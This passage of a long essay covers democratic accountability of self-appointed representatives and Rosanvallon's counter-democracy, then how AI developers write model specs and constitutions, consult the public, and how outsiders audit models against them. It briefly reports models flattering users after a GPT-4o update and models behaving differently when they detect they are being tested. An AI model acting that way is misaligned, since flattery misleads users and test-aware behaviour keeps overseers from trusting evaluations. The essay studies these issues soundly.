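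Her other case comes from Ghana. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published a report arguing that the national health insurance scheme might cover as few as 18 percent of Ghanaians, although the authorities had implied 62 percent. The insurance authority called the research sloppy, but later changed its method of counting and produced a much lower estimate. Rubenstein judges this campaign more consistent with democracy and justice than the one on Congolese minerals.

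The two campaigns also differed in how much their organisers needed a mandate. In Ghana, Oxfam and its partners checked a number, and the authority could check theirs in return. The report also called for free health care paid for mainly from taxes, but the Ghanaian government remained free to refuse. ENOUGH and Global Witness helped write rules that affected people's livelihoods in another country. In Pettit's terms, they had moved from editing to authorship, so it mattered much more that Congolese miners had no say in the rules.

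### Representatives who appoint themselves

Laura Montanaro, another political theorist, is less willing than Rubenstein to set representation aside. In a 2012 article and a later book, *Who Elected Oxfam?*, she argues that people can appoint themselves as representatives and sometimes do the job democratically. An earlier paper, *Self-Authorized Representatives*, uses the example of the musician Bono, who claims to represent the interests of Africans on AIDS, debt and trade. Africans didn't elect him and have no formal way to remove him, but he might still raise interests that governments would otherwise ignore.

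Montanaro's test distinguishes the affected constituency, whose interests are at stake, from the authorising constituency, which can in practice approve the representative or call him to account. In a mayoral election, the two overlap a good deal. In Bono's case, the affected people are Africans, while the people whose approval gives him influence may be Western politicians and fans. The less the two groups overlap, the weaker his claim to be a democratic representative.

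She also asks whether a self-appointed representative includes people on equal terms, acts publicly and leaves them able to decide matters for themselves. A claim to speak for a group can help its members decide. People may not realise they share a problem until someone says so, and Montanaro argues in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* that they can then accept or reject what that person says on their behalf. This works only if they hear the claim and can reject it in a way others will notice, and a miner who disagrees with a campaign in Washington may be able to do neither.

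The Loop's *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* describes an experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania that tested whether contact with unelected activists who shared their views made people more satisfied with democracy. It did for some, most clearly for those whose parties were not in government. Unelected activists may therefore give the losers of an election a sense that someone is on their side. But a person may feel well represented by an activist whom she cannot hold to account and who would ignore her if she disagreed.

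### A campaign group with three donors

Suppose a city has built an incinerator and a campaign group monitors its smoke. The group has six employees and three donors, one of whom owns a recycling company. The people who live downwind are mostly poor tenants, and few of them have heard of the group. The group finds a pollutant in the smoke at twice the legal limit and demands that the city close the plant.

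On Pettit's view, the group may challenge the plant because anyone may. "The smoke is over the legal limit" is a reason everyone can accept. The donor's hope of selling more recycling is not such a reason, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. A court or regulator should hear both the group and the plant's operator, and if the figures are accurate, it doesn't much matter who paid for them.

Rubenstein's idea of surrogate accountability gives the group another reason to act, since the tenants have no practical way to punish the operator themselves. It also raises the question of what the tenants want, which the figures don't show. Some may work at the plant and prefer new filters to closure, so the group ought to find out before it decides what penalty to seek. If the tenants later form their own association, the group has less reason to act in their place.

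Montanaro's test is the hardest for the group to pass, at least if it claims to speak for the tenants. They are the affected constituency, but the three donors can shut the group down by withdrawing their money. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, similarly distinguish a delegation model, in which those who entrusted someone with power judge how he uses it, from a participation model, in which those affected by it do. The group is accountable to its donors in the first way but hardly at all to the tenants in the second. It could become more accountable to the tenants by publishing its funding and holding meetings at which they could openly reject its demands. Success might make the problem worse, because Grant and Keohane find that the constraints on non-governmental organisations, such as the risk to their reputation, are weaker for strong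 organisations than for weak ones.

Suppose the operator offers to install filters if the group ends its campaign and promises that the tenants will not sue. The group can end its own campaign, but it can't promise anything for the tenants, because they never authorised it to. It didn't need their authorisation to publish its measurements. The donors' influence over those measurements may be hard to detect, because the group could publish only accurate figures and still never test the recycling company's waste water.

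## How organised distrust goes wrong, and the institutions proposed to keep it useful

In the city with the incinerator, every watchdog might do its job well while nobody worked out what to do with the rubbish. Rosanvallon calls this condition the unpolitical and considers it the dark side of counter-democracy.

### Control without an overall view

Part of the trouble is that as controls multiply, people find it harder to see how they fit together or to imagine a different general policy, so they judge measures one at a time. Controls also distance society from government. Watchdogs prove their worth by weakening the government, and citizens who rely on them come to behave like demanding customers who accept no responsibility for the result. *La democracia exigente*, Annunziata's essay on Rosanvallon's theory, treats this fragmentation and distance as two complementary senses of the unpolitical.

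Politicians respond by becoming cautious. Voters fear losses more than they hope for gains, so a minister does better by avoiding blame than by attempting a large reform. Citizens then complain that government is timid, although their own pressure helped to make it so. Rosanvallon concludes that a stronger leader like Churchill or de Gaulle wouldn't solve the problem. He may overstate the effect of public pressure, since Macron pushed through his pension reform in 2023 despite months of protest.

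Some governments try to regain trust by giving up part of their authority to their critics. Rosanvallon thinks this weakens a national government, because it loses real power. International institutions benefit more. The United Nations and the European Union accredit, consult and even fund some campaign groups, which in return recognise the institutions' role. A weak institution can therefore gain standing from the groups that monitor it, though a group that depends on it for money or access may criticise it less harshly.

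### Populism as an excess of distrust

Rosanvallon begins with the familiar description of populism as the claim that a single, pure people faces corrupt elites and foreigners. He finds this too broad because totalitarian movements make a more radical version of the same claim. He therefore defines populism as counter-democracy that has taken over the rest of democracy, with oversight, prevention and judgment each pushed to excess.

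Rosanvallon's example of excessive oversight is Marat. In 1774 Marat urged people to watch their government closely and restrain its excesses, which few democrats would dispute. But soon after starting his newspaper, *L'Ami du peuple*, in 1789, he came to regard every government as a conspiracy. Someone who believes this has no reason to support a better candidate, because they expect any ruler to turn out to be a tyrant. Rosanvallon therefore thinks unlimited suspicion ends in passivity.

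His example for prevention is the Poujadists, a French movement that grew out of a tax revolt. Its candidates stood in the 1956 election with no programme except opposition to the government, and the movement used posters to tell voters to throw the incumbents out.

Judgment becomes excessive when trials turn into a cruel spectacle and people treat power itself as criminal. Rosanvallon says populists of this kind care little about sharing wealth more fairly. They want to punish people they consider parasites, including immigrants and welfare claimants whom they suspect of fraud.

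Heidenreich doubts that this definition can show where healthy distrust ends, for example when watching a member of parliament becomes pathological. He also points out that nationalist parties such as France's Front national want to enact policies as well as block them. He would rather ask whether politicians claim to embody the will of a uniform people, which they can do in government or in opposition. Rosanvallon seems to have seen the difficulty too. Heidenreich notes that in 2011 Rosanvallon described populism by three simplifications, about who the people are, how political procedures work, and whether politics divides friends from enemies. Rosanvallon later wrote a book on populism, *The Populist Century* (English edition 2021).

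Asking whether the watcher could ever reach a favourable conclusion partly answers Heidenreich's question. Brazil's auditors gave some mayors clean reports, but Marat would never have told his readers that a minister had done his job well. The test is harder to apply to prevention, since even a sensible protest seldom ends in praise for the government.

### Markets that everyone watches

Rosanvallon thinks the methods of counter-democracy are more fully developed in companies and markets than in politics. Banks, for example, monitor one another, but they share the same general opinion of the market, so they can all be wrong together. An outside supervisor can correct this if it has the power to impose penalties. Auditors check companies' accounts, and agencies rate their bonds. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, publicly traded American companies have also had to give employees a way to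 report irregularities anonymously.

Investors have something like a veto. An investor who distrusts a company can sell its shares without proposing a better strategy or agreeing on one with anybody else. If enough investors do this, the managers are in trouble. Rosanvallon sees the market as an anonymous, negative power that binds everyone and that nobody can take over.

As these controls spread, people gave up on choosing who runs companies. In the 1960s the French reformer François Bloch-Lainé proposed, with the unions' support, that industrial firms should have elected leaders who answered to an assembly of workers, consumers and shareholders. Rosanvallon thought that nobody would seriously defend such a plan by the time he was writing. Over the same period, the gap between managers' and ordinary workers' pay had widened, and so had the gap between the returns to capital and to labour.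 He concludes that capitalism can become "both more transparent and more inegalitarian".

He doesn't claim that closer inspection caused the gap. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and they can be accurate even while the managers take a growing share of the income. Auditors can also miss inaccurate accounts, as the scandals at the American companies Enron and WorldCom showed.

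### When exposure makes voters withdraw

Rosanvallon thinks that transparency has partly replaced older political aims. People who no longer know what they want a government to do can still demand to see everything it does. But transparency doesn't itself provide housing or pensions, and constant constraint may make it harder for a government to provide them, so people end up more disillusioned than before. The political scientist Ivan Krastev has also argued that transparency can feed mistrust.

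An experiment in Mexico tested whether people who learn about corruption turn against the culprits or give up on voting. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015), in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, used federal auditors' reports on twelve municipalities, with 2,360 voting precincts in total, in the states of Jalisco, Morelos and Tabasco. A week before the 2009 municipal elections, the researchers distributed flyers door to door in randomly chosen precincts. Every flyer included a statement that the mayor was responsible for public lighting, safe water, sewers and local roads, along with how much money was available and how much was spent.

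In some precincts, the flyer also gave the percentage of the money that the mayor had spent corruptly, for example through fake receipts or inflated invoices. In others, it gave a figure unrelated to corruption, such as the share of the money that went to services for the poor. Other precincts received no flyers. The parties could not respond by canvassing because the legal campaign period had already ended.

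The corruption flyers reduced turnout by 2.5 percent. Votes for the mayor's party, as a share of registered voters, also fell by 2.5 percent, but so did votes for its challengers. The parties' relative positions therefore changed little, even though the flyers gave voters official evidence against one of them. The effects were larger where the flyers reported more corruption. Residents also became less likely to identify with the mayor's party.

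Most people already thought their government was dishonest, and the flyers strengthened this belief only where they reported a lot of corruption. The experiment is therefore better evidence that exposing corruption can discourage people than that it makes them more mistrustful. Chong and colleagues suggest that voters may have concluded that no politician could stay out of corruption. In line with this, the flyers had larger effects where the challengers were local congressmen, who have an especially poor reputation in Mexico.

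In Brazil, by contrast, corrupt mayors lost votes after audits were published. Brazilians must vote by law, and the mayors in that study could run again. Mexican mayors could not, so voters there could punish only the party. Compulsory voting can't be the whole explanation, since Chong and colleagues cite another Brazilian experiment in which publicising one candidate's criminal record reduced turnout. Exposure probably helps voters most when they can remove the person responsible and believe that somebody else would do better.

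### Who can use these powers

Schmitter complains that *Counter-Democracy* has no entry for "equality" in its index. Access to the three powers of oversight, prevention and judgment is very uneven, because only some citizens can gather information, publicise it and reach judgments that others will take seriously. He finds it ironic that Rosanvallon most fears populism, since many more people take part when it arises. Schmitter thinks that elites largely stage-manage the three powers, and that they take some notice of everyone else only because they might lose control. Populism could therefore be a necessary corrective, at least for a time.

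Heidenreich also notes that lobbyists, and not only the oppressed, can go to court. He suggests that someone could write a history of counter-democracy as a series of attempts by elites to limit what voters decide.

Rosanvallon discusses inequality, mostly near the end of the book. He mentions the gap in pay and that some groups have more resources than others for taking part in citizens' forums. He doesn't apply this criticism to lawsuits and campaigns, where it seems at least as strong. In later work, which Annunziata describes, he argues that growing inequality since the 1980s has reversed the welfare state's progress. He wants to rebuild equality first as a relationship in which people can differ without anyone having special privileges or living apart from the rest.

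This later work deals with wealth and status more than with Schmitter's complaint. Even if the gap between rich and poor were narrower, a lawyer would find it easier to sue the city than a cleaner would.

Schmitter's defence of populism is less convincing. The threat of a revolt may win excluded people some attention, but they can't control who becomes the target of the anger. If Rosanvallon is right, the targets are often immigrants and welfare claimants, who are among those least able to use counter-democratic powers. Neither writer gives much evidence of how often populism helps or harms such people.

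### The wish to escape partisanship

In *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), the political theorist Nadia Urbinati raises another objection. She criticises philosophers who support democracy but worry that its partisanship destroys independent and impartial judgment. She calls their attraction to something above party conflict "unpolitical", while Rosanvallon uses the word for the lack of a shared view. She objects that they use deliberation as an antidote to democracy's own procedures, and that their aspiration to rise above party conflict reveals a negative conception of democracy.

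Pettit's proposal for an independent sentencing commission invites this criticism. The commission might well choose better penalties than politicians do, but people disagree about both what reduces crime and what punishment is for. If the commission decides both questions, those who disagree with it can no longer change the policy simply by winning an election.

Rosanvallon can answer part of the objection because he wants citizens to argue more openly about some subjects, such as who pays for pensions, how to insure the unemployed and how to share out taxes. He contrasts this with the "calm, almost technical" discussion that some theorists of deliberation imagine. The objection is stronger against independent bodies that evaluate governments, since their value depends on their distance from party politics.

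### The modern mixed regime

Medieval writers looked for a constitution that would combine the best of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. Rosanvallon thinks democracy itself needs to be a mixture of elections, counter-democracy and what he calls the work of the political, meaning public reflection and argument about the rules of a shared life. An elected government left to itself tends to become a kind of aristocracy, and counter-democracy on its own can turn into populism. Political reflection also carries risks, including a longing for bold decisions and excessive faith in procedures for debate.

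Earlier attempts to make counter-democracy an official institution, including Pennsylvania's Council of Censors and the French Tribunate, had failed. Rosanvallon thinks this was because an institution that only checks the government cannot remain untouched by politics. He therefore wants many watchdogs, none of which may claim to be the only voice of public discontent.

Some of the proposed institutions could include citizens chosen by lot, who would investigate the government or sit on independent authorities. Citizen boards could evaluate particular agencies, and juries could hear cases of corruption. Rosanvallon would also require people with the power to block decisions to explain themselves. When he was writing, a French president could dissolve parliament without giving a reason, and constitutional courts in many countries did not have to justify their rulings. He prefers this requirement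 to electing judges, because judges would have to explain every decision to the public but would face voters only occasionally.

Selection by lot would partly answer Schmitter's objection, since it could give a cleaner the same chance of a seat as a lawyer. Schmitter finds the chapter disappointing and quotes the proposal about judges' reasons as an example of its platitudes. That seems a little harsh, because reasons give lawyers and newspapers something specific to criticise.

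Rosanvallon admits that these reforms would not by themselves cure the unpolitical. He thinks politics must also make society "legible", so that people can see how its arrangements work and who pays for whom. A debate about pensions, for instance, should show how much money passes between generations. He quotes Constant's remark that the modern individual, "lost in the multitude", hardly ever perceives his own influence. In the city with the incinerator, legibility might begin with an account of what each plan for the rubbish would cost and which neighbourhoods would bear the burden. Rosanvallon says no single institution could supply such a view of a whole society, and he leaves it rather unclear who should try to provide it.

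### A council, commissions and civic watchdogs

Rosanvallon made more specific proposals in *Good Government* (English edition 2018). He argues that the executive has overtaken parliament as the most important institution in modern democracies, so citizens need some control over it between elections. He calls this permanent democracy. According to a review in Inside Story, he wants three kinds of body to support it.

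A council on democratic performance would put the principles of permanent democracy into legal form. Public commissions would organise debates on important social questions, assess how democratically the government makes policy and check whether it carries out its policies. Civic vigilance organisations would act as watchdogs and help educate citizens and involve them in politics. Voters would approve a charter of democratic action, which would eventually become part of the constitution. Bodies such as France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, created in 2013, would enforce the charter.

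The three bodies mainly carry out oversight, and their tasks do not include making or cancelling policies. Voters, parliament or a court would still have to act if a commission found that the government had ignored its own law.

Heidenreich finds these proposals unconvincing, largely because of the council. It would rate the quality of political communication, and its members would work collegially, which reminds him of the Académie française, France's official authority on the French language. He asks where such a council would get its democratic legitimacy. He fears that it would create a rival elite of experts and quietly weaken citizens' equal right to take part, even if it looked like a check on the elite.

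Heidenreich thinks Rosanvallon gives up too easily on political parties, which Rosanvallon considers to be in irreversible decline. At a party conference, members can adopt a programme, make their leaders justify themselves and threaten to vote them out, so a party can both propose policy and control its leaders. Whether members have these powers depends largely on the law. Dutch law allowed Geert Wilders to sit in parliament for a party of which he was the only member, while German law requires parties to be democratic internally. In 2016, Heidenreich credited the German law with helping to keep populist parties from establishing themselves there. That claim now looks weak, since the populist Alternative für Deutschland entered the federal parliament the following year.

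His objection to the council is stronger than his case for parties. A defender of Rosanvallon could reply that a council, like a court, can earn legitimacy by being impartial. This would work fairly well for a body that checked whether a ministry had spent its money as parliament intended, because anyone could compare the findings with the accounts. Judging political communication impartially is much harder. A minister who calls a tax rise "fair" may be misleading voters or may simply disagree with the council about fairness. Drawing the members by lot, as Rosanvallon suggested for other bodies, would at least prevent experts from choosing one another, but ordinary citizens would need time and advice to judge a government's work.

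## Who decides the values of AI models, and why the public's part is in doubt

In *Good Government*, Rosanvallon wanted voters to approve a charter that would bind the people who govern them. AI developers also have charters, but they approve these themselves. A company drafts a document describing how its models should behave, trains the models towards it, tests them and revises the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their documents, and researchers at both have asked members of the public for advice.

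### From a draft to a trained model

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and published the first version in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and dozens have written parts of the text. They may propose changes in response to public complaints, problems in testing, a new safety policy or a new product. A group from several departments approves the final version.

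The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes its models will show within about three months. Researchers use training methods to teach that behaviour, then check the results with a set of test scenarios. When training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may correct the model or resolve the conflict by changing the Spec, though it would have to make that change in public.

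A model often receives conflicting instructions, and the Spec ranks them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority, in force since September 2025: root, system, developer (here, a business that builds a product with the model), user and guideline. A rule near the top overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user who asks the model to mock him for fun overrides a weaker rule against abuse. Users and businesses can therefore change a good deal, but only within limits that OpenAI sets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions.

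The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the text around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level, where users can. Mowshowitz regretted both changes. He may still persuade OpenAI, which has invited comments on the new values and the trade-offs between them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), but the company makes the final decision.

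Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for its Claude models, on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that during training, a model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own answers. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic also uses it to produce training data and rank possible answers. Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and intends all other training and instructions to be consistent with it. Anthropic writes the document mainly for Claude, unlike OpenAI's Spec, which is mainly for people.

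*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, and thanks outside reviewers in its acknowledgements. Anthropic released the text under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it, but an altered copy affects Claude only if Anthropic decides to train on it.

Written documents make the choice of values easier to see. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Its values come from thousands of small judgments that nobody has written up as principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than these workers' judgments.

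Someone will still have to decide what the document should contain, even as the technology improves. OpenAI points out that a more intelligent model can solve a mathematical problem without extra rules, but intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. If a novelist asks how a character might poison someone, a full answer helps the novelist and might occasionally help a poisoner. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much of that risk to accept.

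The public has no part in writing a model's values when the company makes such choices alone. It has only a small part when a small sample of people advises and the company decides what to do with the advice. When the models have already influenced the opinions that are supposed to direct them, the process is circular. Judging by how OpenAI and Anthropic draft and approve their documents, the public has no part in writing most of the text, though researchers at both companies have tried to give it a larger role in at least part of the process.

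### A constitution from public votes

The best-known early attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic announced in October 2023. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers collected guidelines for AI behaviour through a public voting system and used the votes to select some of them. They then grouped and rewrote these by hand as principles, trained a model on the resulting constitution and evaluated it.

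*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own, or better. Companies therefore have one less excuse for leaving the public out, since they can't simply assume that public input would make their products worse. But the finding doesn't show that the constitution expressed what the public wanted. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) credits four researchers, in its statement of contributions, with turning the public's input into a constitution. They may have done it very faithfully, but a principle can change a good deal when someone merges it with two others and rewrites the result.

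*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also raises the problem that the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Elections have this problem too, but the losers had a vote and can try again. Someone who never heard of the voting exercise has less reason to accept its result. This matters most for minorities with unusual needs, such as people who depend on a model to read documents aloud and would notice a badly chosen rule long before others.

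### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the version of the Spec that it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A fuller exercise followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. For this exercise, the company recruited roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, although they could write their comments in their own language.

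The participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices. Unlike a protest, a ranking shows which answer people would accept if they couldn't have their favourite. But OpenAI had chosen the requests and generated the answers, so participants could say little about problems it hadn't thought of.

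To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers using the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. Its staff reviewed these internally, also considering safety policy, products already in development and whether a model could follow the rule reliably.

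OpenAI adopted some proposals from its collective alignment exercise, put off others and rejected the rest. The *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 credit the exercise with "several other improvements" to the Spec, though most of the changes they list had other origins. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes OpenAI did not adopt concerned erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular people.

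OpenAI had respectable reasons for caution. Participants compared answers to particular requests but did not have to weigh one principle against another, such as the freedom to write erotica against children's safety. They also could not see whether someone might use a rule on political content to manipulate people on a large scale. A legislature would want to discuss these things too, but it answers to voters for its decisions, whereas the participants had no further part after sending in their rankings. OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation that it did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

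A larger sample would make the results more precise without giving the participants more power. If OpenAI had asked a million people and put their answers through the same internal review, it could still have rejected any of those answers.

### A council that chooses

In June 2026 the writer Kevin Frazier proposed in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that the United States pick 100 citizens at random to serve for two years on a People's AI Constitution Council. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research groups, and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three.

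This would meet some of the objections to OpenAI's survey, because the council would have time to learn about trade-offs and a company that ignored its choice would lose the contracts. Companies could still accept that loss, or sell other models with different values to everyone else, but Frazier expects that few would turn down the business and that many private customers would come to prefer the approved standards.

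The citizens would choose among texts that others had written. If AI companies had drafted all the strong candidates, the council might do little more than choose among the companies' values. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the briefing, so the companies could influence how members understood the options. The route for public submissions helps with the first problem if an outside group can afford to draft a serious constitution and gather the signatures. An American council would also have no better claim than an American company to choose values for users in Kenya or Japan.

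### When models help to interpret the public

Circular authorship can begin in the consultation. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, one of the four answers to each request came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI compared that ranking with people's own. OpenAI notes that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80 percent agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's tastes rather than what the Spec says.

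OpenAI also used models to help turn the answers into proposals, and tried two methods. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether the changes made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as a sign that people would want a model to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent.

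But a researcher can't read a million responses. OpenAI says that the human-led method will work less well as it consults more people, so enlarging a small sample would probably hand more of the interpretation to models. It also concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts harder to understand. As a compromise, models could sort the responses, and a random group of participants could then check whether the resulting proposals match what they meant. This would take far less work than having people read everything, and it would catch at least the worst misreadings.

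### When models change what the public wants

The deeper worry is that AI models may change people's opinions before anyone consults them. Imagine a student who has used a chatbot since she was twelve. It has always refused to write harsh attacks on politicians, and she has come to think of this as what chatbots do. Asked in a survey whether models should write such attacks, she says no. The company counts her answer as support for its rule, even though she may have given it because she grew up with that rule.

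A survey can't distinguish her from someone who reached the same view independently. The 80 percent agreement in OpenAI's exercise is ambiguous in the same way. People may have agreed with the Spec because OpenAI had understood what they wanted, or because they were used to models that behave roughly as it describes. OpenAI recruited people with varied experience of AI, so comparing heavy users with people who had hardly used it could help show which explanation is right. But even if heavy users agreed much more often, familiarity might not be the reason, because people who like how a chatbot behaves are also more likely to keep using it.

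A randomised experiment can better test whether a model changes people's opinions if some people discuss a political question with it and others talk to it about something else. But changing opinions in one conversation is far from changing the public as a whole.

Suppose 48 percent of a country wants to ban models from writing political advertisements, and an experiment finds that support is four percentage points higher just after people discuss the ban with a model. The same measured effect could leave the ban's supporters in the minority or make them a majority, depending on how many people have such conversations and how much of the effect lasts. If half the country has one and half of the effect fades within a month, national support rises by one point, to 49 percent. If everyone has one and none of the effect fades, support reaches 52 percent.

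Outside an experiment, people also choose what to talk about, and most will not ask a chatbot about advertising law. They hear other opinions from friends and newspapers. Different models might push people in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out. But a single conversation cannot show the effect of years of use. The student in the example was also never the target of persuasion, so an experiment in which a model argues for a policy would not measure what happened to her.

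OpenAI's rules address the more deliberate kind of influence. The company has promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. In one example from the new Spec, which Mowshowitz reproduces, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics think of the decision, without quietly slanting the answer towards the user's party. The Spec also warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" would undermine human agency. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and can revise them, and they do little about opinions that people form simply by getting used to a product.

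### All opinions come from somewhere

One could reply that parents, schools, churches, newspapers, political parties and governments all shape everyone's preferences. If influence were enough to disqualify an opinion, no election would be valid. People can also be persuaded without losing their independence. If a model gives the student a true and relevant fact about political advertising, and she changes her mind because of it, her new opinion is as much her own as one she got from a good teacher.

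This reply is right about influence in general, but some kinds are worse than others. A teacher who changes a student's mind about pensions does not usually run the pension system, whereas a governing party that owns the country's main television channel can help create the approval it then cites as its mandate. People object to this even if every programme is accurate, because the party chooses which accurate things they hear. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it consulted people who had learned about AI mostly from its own models.

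The views a model expresses may also be harder to challenge than a newspaper's. A newspaper's readers all see the same article, so a rival paper can criticize it the next day. Conversations with a model are mostly private and differ between users, so critics may not know what it has said. If millions of people rely on two or three models with similar values, they are also less likely to happen upon a different view. All of this can occur even if the developer doesn't intend to persuade anyone.

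Whether the public could still turn against the models' values is probably a more useful question than whether models have influenced the public. To turn against those values, people would need to hear serious criticism of them from someone other than the developer, and to have seen models that behave differently. Users can already meet part of this requirement by trying competing products. It would be harder to meet if the competitors copied one another's documents, or if most people never changed the settings on the first chatbot they used.

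Consulting more people would not solve this problem, because a million people with the same habits would give much the same answers as a thousand. A developer could show participants several models trained on different constitutions, without saying which was its own, and let critics of each model make their case before the vote. Participants would still bring their habits, but they could compare them with the alternatives.

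## How outsiders monitor AI developers

People who had no part in writing a developer's rules for its models can still check whether the models follow them. They need only the published rules and access to the models, which the developer sells to almost anyone. They can't see how the developer trains and supervises its models unless it gives them access or an employee tells them.

### Testing models against their own rules

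In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they call the first systematic audit of models against their developers' published rules. Earlier that year, in April, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users, which went against OpenAI's Model Spec.

The researchers started with 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One OpenAI rule, for example, is that models should be "rationally optimistic". The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to generate situations in which each rule would matter and turn them into messages a user might send. One message for the optimism rule was from a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The researchers kept 20 messages per rule, or 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. They then sent the messages to 16 models from six developers and had other models judge whether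 each reply followed the rule. GPT-4.1's reply to the student failed because it made unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passed because its encouragement was more balanced.

For the main result, each developer's own model judged the replies, so a developer would have little reason to call the judge hostile. Models followed their own developer's rules about 82 percent of the time for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. These scores don't rank the companies fairly, because each company had a different set of rules, and Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on an experimental chatbot. The scores also don't show how often the models broke rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages to draw out both good and bad replies. The developers have since replaced the models, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

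Some of the failures were the fault of the test. One OpenAI rule required models to respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR might save someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it. A developer that trained its model to score better on this rule could make it less useful in a medical emergency.

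Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the rules that developers write for their models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers sent the requests to twelve models from four developers and looked for those that the models answered very differently, on the theory that models diverge where their instructions are unclear.

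Zhang and colleagues then asked three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge whether the replies of five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the majority found that at least one of the five replies broke the Spec in 24 percent of cases, and that all five did in 1.1 percent. Where the five models disagreed sharply, those figures rose to 82 percent and 5.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably contradict each other. When they read through such cases, they found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the Spec.

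The results depend heavily on the three judges, any two of whom agreed only about 70 percent of the time. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five replies failed in 9.7 percent of cases when a majority of judges had to object, but in 49.4 percent when one objection was enough. Some of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

### What a clean result proves

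Suppose a tester writes 300 requests that fairly represent what people ask a model about elections, and the model breaks no rule in any of its replies. If the model broke a rule 1 percent of the time, its chance of passing all 300 tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, but cannot claim much more. If the model answers a million such requests a day, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 10,000 violations daily.

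The tester would need about 30,000 clean results to bring the limit down to one violation in 10,000. SpecEval runs only 20 tests for each rule, so a model with a perfect score could still break a rule as often as about one time in seven.

This calculation assumes that the requests are representative, which an outsider can't easily ensure. Most conversations with a model are private, so the developer knows far better than the tester what people ask. The model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found this in earlier joint work. Outside testers can therefore expose a fault more easily than they can clear a model, since one clear violation proves that the model can break the rule even if the requests weren't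 representative.

The researchers pay for such tests themselves and don't need the developer's consent. However, the developer doesn't have to respond, and the researchers have no way to punish it. Neither study reports that a company changed a model or a rule because of the findings.

### Report cards for companies

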